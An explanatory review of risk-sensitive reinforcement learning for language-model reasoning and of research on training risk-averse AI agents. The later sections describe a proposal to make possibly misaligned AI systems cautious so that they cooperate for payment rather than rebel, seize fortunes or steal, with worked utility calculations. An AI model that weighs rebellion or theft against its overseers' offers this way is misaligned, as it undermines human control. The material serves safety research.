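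Yue and colleagues observed this kind of decline in 2025. According to *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), they found that models trained with verifiable rewards scored below their base models on pass@k when k was large. One likely reason is that training can only reinforce correct answers that the policy samples. The policy samples familiar solutions far more often than unusual ones, so probability concentrates on a few solutions that were already likely.

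### The risk-sensitive advantage

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training, samples a group of answers to each prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The original algorithm also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Jiang and colleagues leave this step out because it introduces bias.

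Their method, risk-sensitive GRPO (RS-GRPO), maximises the exponential utility of the rewards on each prompt, averaged over prompts, with κ above 0. Only the advantage changes. For answer i, with reward r_i, it becomes

A_i = (1/κ) × [exp(κ × r_i) / (group average of exp(κ × r)) − 1].

As κ approaches 0, this returns to the reward minus the group average. The table shows the advantages for two groups of 16 answers.

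| Correct answers in the group | Answer | GRPO | RS-GRPO, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | correct | 0.94 | 2.14 |
| 1 of 16 | wrong | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| 15 of 16 | correct | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 15 of 16 | wrong | −0.94 | −0.43 |

RS-GRPO multiplies every advantage by 2.28 in the first group and by 0.46 in the second. Yu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* that, with right-or-wrong rewards, RS-GRPO always scales GRPO's advantages by a single multiplier for the whole group. It therefore changes only how strongly each prompt affects training, and favours the same answers to a given prompt as GRPO does. An unusual correct solution gets no bonus over a familiar one.

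This depends on computing the utility separately for each prompt. If all prompts shared one pool of rewards, each either one or zero, the pool's exponential utility would depend only on overall accuracy, so hard and easy prompts would get the same weight at any κ.

### How difficulty sets the weight

If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the exponential utility of its reward is (1/κ) × log(1 − p + p × e^κ). Differentiating with respect to p gives the value of a small improvement on that prompt:

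weight = (e^κ − 1) / (κ × (1 − p + p × e^κ)).

At κ = 2, prompts that the policy solves less than 34% of the time gain weight and the rest lose it. The weight is about 2.4 for a prompt with a 5% solve rate and 0.47 for one with a 90% solve rate. When κ is near 0, both weights are about 1.

*CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to place risk-seeking objectives between average-reward training and maximum likelihood, which maximises the average of log p. As κ approaches 0, the weight approaches 1 for every p, which gives average-reward training. As κ grows, the weight multiplied by κ approaches 1/p, the maximum-likelihood weight. At κ = 8 and p = 0.05, for example, the weight times κ is 19.9, and 1/p is 20.

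*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why maximum likelihood should help with repeated sampling. The maximum likelihood gradient equals the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Average-reward training keeps only the first term. The paper's method, MaxRL, approximates the full sum by dividing the update by the number of correct answers in the group. With 16 answers per group, a prompt solved 1% of the time gets a weight of about 14, whereas exact maximum likelihood would give it 100.

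| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential utility, κ = 2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Exponential utility, κ = 8 | 12.1 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Exact maximum likelihood | 100 | 20 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Pass@4 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| GRPO with division by the standard deviation | 10.1 | 4.6 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Exponential utility, κ = −2 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 1.9 |
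| CVaR for each prompt, q = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The last two rows show why risk aversion is a poor fit here. The worst fifth of answers to a prompt are all wrong until the policy solves the prompt more than 80% of the time. At p = 0.05, per-prompt CVaR is therefore zero and flat, so it provides no gradient on the hardest prompts. At p = 0.9, half of the worst fifth is correct, and any increase in p raises CVaR five times as much as it raises the average.

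Raising κ from 2 to 8 barely changes the weight at p = 0.05 but sharply reduces it on easier prompts. Much of the effect of a large κ is therefore to reduce training on problems the policy already solves. The pass@4 objective gives these problems almost no weight, which Jiang and colleagues think can limit pass@1.

Risk-seeking training makes better use of rare successes, but no weight helps if every answer in a group is wrong, because then all the advantages are zero. With 16 answers per group, this happens 44% of the time when the probability of a correct answer is p = 0.05, and 85% of the time when p = 0.01.

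### Escaping a second-best answer

Jiang and colleagues also argue that risk-seeking training helps a policy leave a mediocre solution for a better one. They tested this on a problem with 100 possible actions. The best action earned 1.0, and each policy started concentrated around another action that earned 0.6. Policies with κ below 4 stayed at 0.6, while those with κ of 4 or more reached 1.0.

A smaller case shows how average-reward training gets stuck. Suppose three answers earn rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the policy gives them with probabilities of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09. The average reward is 0.55, so the second-best answer is slightly better than average. Because that answer is so common, a gradient step raises its score (the number that the policy converts into a probability) ten times as much as the best answer's, and the best answer's probability falls. With risk-seeking training at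 κ = 8, the second-best answer gets a small negative advantage, and the best answer's probability rises.

They prove that a large enough κ always makes the first step favour the best answer, but that increasing κ beyond some point shrinks the improvement. However, the trap arises only if some answer earns an intermediate reward. Every answer in their maths experiments earned 0 or 1, so this argument does not directly explain the results.

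### Results on six mathematics benchmarks

Jiang and colleagues trained five models with 16 answers per prompt and tested them on MATH500, which has 500 problems, and on five sets of 30 or 40 competition problems: AIME 2024 and 2025, HMMT February 2024 and 2025, and CMIMC 2025. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks for three of the models, with κ = 2.

| Model and training data | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, RS-GRPO | Pass@32, before training | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, RS-GRPO |
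|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 21.4% | 21.3% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 26.6% | 28.6% | 28.7% | 45.3% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 24.5% | 26.4% | 28.7% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 23.7% | 24.8% | 28.7% | 41.8% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH | 27.7% | 30.3% | 38.4% | 48.1% | 53.1% |

RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by 1.6 to 5 points over GRPO, while pass@1 stayed level or rose by up to 2.6 points. These averages give a 30-problem competition as much weight as MATH500, so solving one more competition problem adds about half a point, and a gain of 4.5 points corresponds to roughly eight more. The training runs were not repeated, but the gains appear across models and training sets, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

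On MATH500, GRPO raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's pass@1 from 50.4% to 56.8% but lowered its pass@32 from 89.6% to 78.4%. RS-GRPO raised pass@1 further, to 59.9%, and lowered pass@32 about half as much, to 83.8%.

Tests with up to 1,024 tries used κ = 8. At high k, GRPO fell below the base model for both Qwen2.5-Math models and Qwen3-4B, while RS-GRPO stayed above it. But RS-GRPO also ended below the base model on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether RS-GRPO extends what a model can solve or only makes its usual solutions more reliable.

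The researchers trained the two Qwen2.5-Math models with κ = 0, 2, 4 and 8. With higher κ, the models solved more of the training problems at least once, but their average training reward grew more slowly. The researchers recommend κ = 2 as a compromise. They also tried starting with a high κ and lowering it, switching to average reward partway through, and giving harder prompts a larger κ. None of these gave a better pass@1 than a fixed κ of 2.

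On Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepMath, two methods that optimise pass@4 more directly than RS-GRPO scored higher on pass@32 (49.8% and 51.0%, against 48.3%) but lower on pass@1 (about 26%, against 28.6%). Other reports, cited in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, also found that training for pass@k can lower pass@1.

### Gains on hard prompts and losses on easy ones

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Jiang and colleagues also compared accuracy on each problem from the five competitions, using 1,024 answers per problem. On 8% of the problems, the model trained with GRPO was never right, while the one trained with RS-GRPO was right in up to 40% of its answers. The reverse was true on 3%. At the easy end, the GRPO model was always right on 3% of the problems where the RS-GRPO model was right in between 60% and 100% of its answers, and the reverse was true on 1%.

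The weights should produce this pattern, because they make training push harder on prompts where success is rare and leave a few more mistakes on easy ones. The increase in mistakes on easy prompts is uncertain, however, because 1% of these problems is only about two problems.

RS-GRPO also produced more distinct final answers. Some of that variety may be unhelpful, since a model can raise its pass@k by guessing more widely without reasoning better. This matters most on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Pass@k is useful only if someone can recognise the correct answer among the k tries. Otherwise, a user has to rely on pass@1 or a majority vote.

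### CurveRL and weights based on rank

Sun and colleagues argue that no fixed function of p is best throughout training. Early on, the policy fails at most prompts, so a fixed formula gives them all similar weights even though some are much closer to being solved than others. Their method, CurveRL, compares each prompt with those in the previous ten batches:

weight = f(p) / F(p),

where f(p) measures how common that solve rate has recently been, and F(p) is the share of recent prompts with that solve rate or a lower one. Prompts that the policy always or never solves are left out.

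Suppose the policy writes eight answers per prompt, and the recent solve rates are spread evenly from 1/8 to 7/8. A prompt at 2/8 then gets half the weight of one at 1/8, and a prompt at 4/8 gets a quarter, as under maximum likelihood. If half of the recent prompts are at 1/8 and only 5% are at 2/8, the weight at 2/8 drops to about a tenth of that at 1/8, so training concentrates on prompts at the most common solve rate.

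They trained two Qwen3 base models on about 53,000 maths problems. Their GRPO baseline divides by the standard deviation, unlike the one in the RS-GRPO experiments. The table averages their results over all eight benchmarks.

| Training | 1.7B, pass@1 | 1.7B, pass@64 | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.7% | 35.6% | 16.3% | 42.0% |
| GRPO | 16.2% | 34.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
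| MaxRL | 16.9% | 38.6% | 26.7% | 51.0% |
| CurveRL | 17.2% | 40.7% | 26.0% | 54.4% |

MaxRL and CurveRL, which both favour hard prompts, beat GRPO on every measure. Sun and colleagues report that CurveRL also improves on MaxRL's pass@1, which is true on the five benchmarks in their main table. Across all eight benchmarks, CurveRL has a higher pass@64 than MaxRL on the larger model, but a slightly lower pass@1.

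Majority voting gives some evidence that the gains are more than lucky guesses. When the smaller model answered each MATH-500 problem 2,048 times, the majority vote was correct on 78.8% of problems with CurveRL, 77.2% with MaxRL and 74.6% with GRPO. The experiments didn't include RS-GRPO, so they support giving hard prompts more weight but not exponential utility specifically.

### A test on a different kind of model

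The closest thing to a replication of RS-GRPO is by Yu and colleagues, who applied it to diffusion language models. These models start with masked text and fill in several tokens at a time instead of writing from left to right. Yu and colleagues mainly wanted to test a version in which κ falls as the model fills in more of the text, but they also tested a constant κ.

On a 4-billion-parameter model, a constant κ of 1.5 raised pass@64 by about 8 points over GRPO on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and pass@1 by about 1 point. On a 30-problem test, 8 points is between two and three problems. Lowering κ within each answer added another 1 to 2 points to pass@64. The best constant κ varied with the benchmark and the number of tries.

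A new loss may appear better only because it changes the size of the updates. To test this, the researchers rescaled the advantages of their varying-κ method to match GRPO's overall size. Pass@1 changed by at most 0.24 points and the method still beat GRPO everywhere, so the gain seems to come from how the method distributes weight.

Other features of the study also weaken its evidence. The researchers chose both κ and the checkpoints using results on the test benchmarks, which can inflate scores, although they chose GRPO's checkpoints the same way. They trained each version once. They also did not keep the original run settings and reconstructed part of the set-up from memory.

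### Whether developers keep the KL penalty

Most of these experiments dropped the KL penalty. Jiang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both set its coefficient to zero, and Sun and colleagues list several other projects that do the same. Yu and colleagues used no penalty on their two main models. On a third, they used a small penalty that measured drift from the policy at the start of each training cycle rather than from the original model.

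The KL penalty is less necessary when a program checks the final answer against a known solution, because such a program is much harder to exploit than a learned reward model. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of maths and code, still includes a KL penalty towards the frozen starting model in its GRPO loss.

Removing every form of KL penalty can also make training unstable. In small from-scratch experiments with a reward only at the end of each task, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO collapsed without one, with its error rising during training. That penalty limited drift from the policy that had generated the current batch, so it stabilised repeated updates on the same answers rather than preserving the reference model's abilities.

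Without a KL penalty, κ matters mainly because training stops early and the model uses the same parameters for all prompts. κ affects which problems improve first and which ones the policy stops solving. A penalty towards the reference model might preserve some of the rare solutions that average-reward training loses, and so reduce the benefit of risk-seeking. Testing this would require varying κ and β together, which none of these experiments did.

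## Teaching a model to make cautious choices, tested on gambles at low and high stakes

"Risk-averse" can describe a training objective that gives extra weight to the policy's lowest-reward answers, or a model that takes the safer option when a prompt offers a gamble. Ordinary DPO has no term for bad outcomes, but it can still teach a model to choose cautiously if the preferred answers in its training pairs are the cautious ones.

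### A gamble that separates the two

Suppose a prompt offers $40 for certain or a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. The table shows the answer that training favours under three ways of setting the reward, leaving out the KL penalty. The risk-averse column uses exponential utility with κ = −0.01, under which the flip's actual payoffs are worth about $38.

| Reward for taking the $40 | Reward for taking the flip | Risk-neutral training favours | Risk-averse training favours |
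|---|---|---|---|
| 1, because judges prefer caution | 0 | the $40 | the $40 |
| 40, the expected payoff | 50, the expected payoff | the flip | the flip |
| 40, the actual payoff | 100 or 0, the actual payoff | the flip | the $40 |

A model trained with a risk-neutral objective learns to choose cautiously if judges reward caution. If the reward is instead the expected payoff, even a risk-averse objective produces a bold model, because the coin flip always earns a reward of 50, with no spread to penalise. Risk aversion in the objective matches risk aversion in the model's choices only when the reward depends on how the coin lands.

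### Why developers might want a cautious chooser

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to be cautious with resources under their own control, such as money and computing power. The aim is to limit the damage if a system has goals its developers did not intend. Suppose such a system estimates that it has a 50% chance of seizing a vast fortune if it rebels and a 51% chance of receiving a promised payment if it cooperates. If it maximises expected wealth, it will cooperate only if the payment is at least about 98% of the fortune. If its utility is instead 1 − exp(−0.01 × wealth in dollars), a payment of $394 is enough, because this utility never exceeds 1, however large the fortune.

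Even a system 10,000 times less risk-averse would accept $3.94 million, so training doesn't need to produce a precise level of risk aversion. But no payment works if the system thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than the payment is to arrive.

This utility function ranks gambles in the same way as exponential utility with κ = −0.01 per dollar. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) because the chooser's existing wealth does not affect its choices. A chooser with this κ takes $40 over the coin flip, but it values a 75% chance of $600 at about $138, so it would choose that chance over a certain $5.

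### From $100 prizes to astronomical ones

Developers can afford to train models on real gambles only if the prizes are small, but the dangerous choices would involve enormous prizes. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to high stakes. The training prizes went up to $100. In the most extreme test prompts, the researchers asked the model to treat impossibly large sums as representing equally large quantities of resources.

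Each prompt casts the model as an artificial agent with its own bank account and asks which option it prefers. One medium-stakes prompt gives a balance of $70,000 and two options:

- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000.

A risk-neutral chooser takes the larger prize, which has an expected gain of $678,800 compared with $14,280, but the target CARA chooser takes the smaller one, a choice many people would find far too cautious. At κ = −0.01 both prizes have almost the same utility, so only the chance of losing everything matters. A model could therefore pass the high-stakes tests by always minimising the chance of the worst outcome, without having learned the utility function.

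For DPO, the researchers built 600 preference pairs, one for each low-stakes prompt. The preferred answer works through the CARA calculation to pick the best option, while the rejected answer uses risk-neutral reasoning. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) reran this training with the released data and settings. They list β = 0.1, three passes through the data and 16 pairs per update, which comes to about 113 updates.

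Supervised fine-tuning made four passes over 1,000 worked CARA answers. Tie training was the same, except that 300 of the questions had two or three options exactly tied for best. Activation steering left the model's parameters unchanged and added a fixed vector to its internal activations while it answered.

At astronomical stakes, Qwen3-8B chose the safe option about 2% of the time before training. The rate rose to about 70% with supervised fine-tuning and with tie training, 52% with DPO and 39% with steering. An earlier abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives 65% for supervised fine-tuning, 67% for tie training and 46% for DPO, so the exact figures vary between versions, though the order of the methods is fairly stable. Even the best models took the risky option about 30% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are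 not yet cautious consistently enough to provide a reliable failsafe.

DPO's lower score is weak evidence against preference training, because DPO had fewer examples and fewer updates. The form of the pairs may also have lowered its score. Each answer is a long calculation, so the loss can fall a lot when the policy learns to make one utility formula more likely than the other, even if its final choice at unfamiliar stakes stays the same. A sweep of β and the learning rate would be a fairer test.

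The researchers also trained a reward model, which scored the CARA reasoning above risk-neutral or overly cautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs. The early comparisons of online and offline training also showed that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Such a reward model could supply the signal for online training, which might narrow the gap.

The effects also appeared in two other sizes of Qwen3, and in Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. According to the earlier abstract, steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama. Training caused no significant loss on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test. The caution partly carried over to gambles over GPU-hours, lives saved and a user's money.

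### The same training on newer models

Dhoot and colleagues applied the three training methods to four newer models. They also tried character training, which uses a "constitution" describing a risk-averse agent. The model answers open-ended questions, and a frozen copy with the constitution in its prompt acts as the teacher. Training lowers the KL divergence from this teacher, so the divergence is the whole training signal here rather than a constraint on it. None of the training questions used the benchmark's format.

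The table gives the percentage of safe choices at astronomical stakes. The last column uses the best of twelve constitutions for each model.

| Model | Before training | Supervised | Tie training | DPO | Character training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.5 | 68.5 | 46.4 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.0 | 63.3 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 38.5 | 31.0 |
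| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5 | 33.5 | 86.5 | 3.5 | 96.5 |

DPO barely changed three of the four models. It succeeded only on Qwen3.8-27B, but all seven of that model's scores on the risk tests are within two percentage points of those for the untrained Qwen3.5-9B. This may be a coincidence or a mix-up between models. Each method had one run per model and each score covers 200 prompts, so sampling error alone can reach 3.5 points. The differences between models are much larger than that, and no method worked well on all four.

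### Other goods and other kinds of prompt

Tie training made Gemma-4-31B more cautious with other goods too, raising its rate of cautious choices with a user's money from 21% to 81%. This counts as successful transfer on the benchmark, but a user may want higher expected returns. Under the constitutions used in character training, the model should follow the user's own risk preferences, and the best constitution raised the rate only to 26%.

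Dhoot and colleagues also tested four other question formats, which placed the decision within a larger task, required a tool call, described the odds in words, or asked the model to divide a budget. Across these formats, one Qwen model made the cautious choice 90% of the time after character training and the other did so 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the methods trained on the benchmark. On the Gemma models, the benchmark-trained methods did as well as character training or better. When the prompt did not list options, models trained on the benchmark often repeated their training template and put the whole budget into the gamble.

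These tests are closer to an agent's real work, but the choices in them still have no consequences. An agent deciding whether to overwrite a database, for example, has to notice the danger and estimate the odds itself. A model could be very cautious when answering a lottery question and still miss that danger entirely.

### Fitting utility functions to a model's choices

To describe models' risk attitudes more precisely, Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, gave six open models many pairs of lotteries. They assumed that a model chooses the riskier lottery with probability σ(b × (its expected utility − the other's expected utility)), where b measures how sensitive the choice is to the difference. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with expected utility as the reward. They then tried many utility functions and checked how well the best one predicted new choices.

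The best utility function predicted 94% of choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 83% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 70% and 75% for the corresponding pretrained models and 60% for a Llama model trained to imitate a reasoning model. Guessing would give about 50%. A utility curve therefore describes some models poorly, and it would be misleading to call those models risk-averse or risk-seeking on the basis of one. All six models had nonetheless scored as "average" on a standard 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, also find a contrast between the risky choices of reasoning and conversational models.

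Prompts could make a model more cautious or more aggressive but gave little control over how much. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the 13-question test went from 23 to 16 with a cautious prompt and to 45 with an aggressive one. Adding up to 40 example choices to the prompt did not help Wang and colleagues match a model to a particular utility function.

Training worked much better. With DPO, the models matched the target function's choices on 85% to 98% of new lotteries. DPO beat supervised fine-tuning in 32 of 36 combinations of model and target, the opposite of the result on Qwen3-8B. One likely reason is that each answer here was a single option. If a policy can only answer A or B, making A more likely makes B less likely, so the DPO margin directly controls the choice. The test lotteries also resembled the training ones, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested at far higher stakes.

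The effect weakened outside lotteries. On a questionnaire about everyday risks, the trained models differed most in their answers about money and much less in their answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life. Training with DPO on financial gambles therefore seems to teach an attitude to those gambles more than general caution.

### Caution as a side effect of alignment

Models can also become cautious without being trained on gambles. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 models five standard tests of risk preference, repeating each question 100 times. Models that described themselves as risk-averse tended to invest less, and the models' risk ranking stayed fairly stable when the sums were 10 or 100 times larger. Models with better safety ratings tended to be more cautious, but the link was weak. Even in the two tests where it was clearest, safety rank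 accounted for only about 9% of the variation in risk rank.

A fine-tuning experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, using supervised fine-tuning rather than a preference loss. They estimate that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduces its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%.

Mistral 7B, which started with the lowest ethics scores, changed most. In one test it had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the bet. Its average bet fell from $5.65 to $1.05 after fine-tuning. When it had $100, its average bet fell from $58.75 to nothing. When both versions were told to love risk, the fine-tuned model bet nothing, whereas the original bet $8.16 of its $10.

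The wording of this test is ambiguous. If the winnings come on top of the returned stake, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, and a CARA chooser with κ = −0.01 would bet about $6 whether it had $10 or $100. If the winnings include the stake, each dollar bet loses 17.5 cents on average, and betting nothing is correct. Mistral also became more cautious on the other tests, which do not have this ambiguity.

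Fine-tuning on content unrelated to risk or ethics can also change a model's risky choices. As a control, Dhoot and colleagues trained Gemma-4-12B on the character of a small-town mineral curator, and its share of cautious choices at medium stakes rose from 18% to 35%. Part of Mistral's change could have a similar cause. Mistral's score on a sentiment task also fell from 70% to 17%, so the training affected more than caution.

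### The cost of too much caution

Ouyang and colleagues tested models that read companies' earnings calls and forecast the companies' investment. Light or moderate alignment sometimes made the forecasts more accurate, but heavily aligned models consistently predicted too little investment. A firm that relied on such forecasts might turn down worthwhile projects.

Too much caution can also make a system less safe. Forethought gives the example of a system that can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. At κ = −0.01, cooperation has an expected utility of 0.50 and theft 0.09. At κ = −0.1, the expected utilities are 0.51 and 0.63, so the more cautious system steals.

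Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes a set of gambles to detect this problem. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly on 82% of them before training and on about 97% or more after supervised fine-tuning or tie training, but on only 62% with the constitution that had come closest to a perfect score at astronomical stakes. With that constitution, the model was also too cautious on every question in a separate test of favourable gambles.

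Character training also made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards to larger later ones. This could undermine Forethought's proposal, which relies on small payments over a long period. At κ = −0.01, the $394 offer is equivalent to about 10 cents a day if the system discounts future payments by 10% a year. A system that discounted future payments more steeply would need higher daily pay to cooperate.
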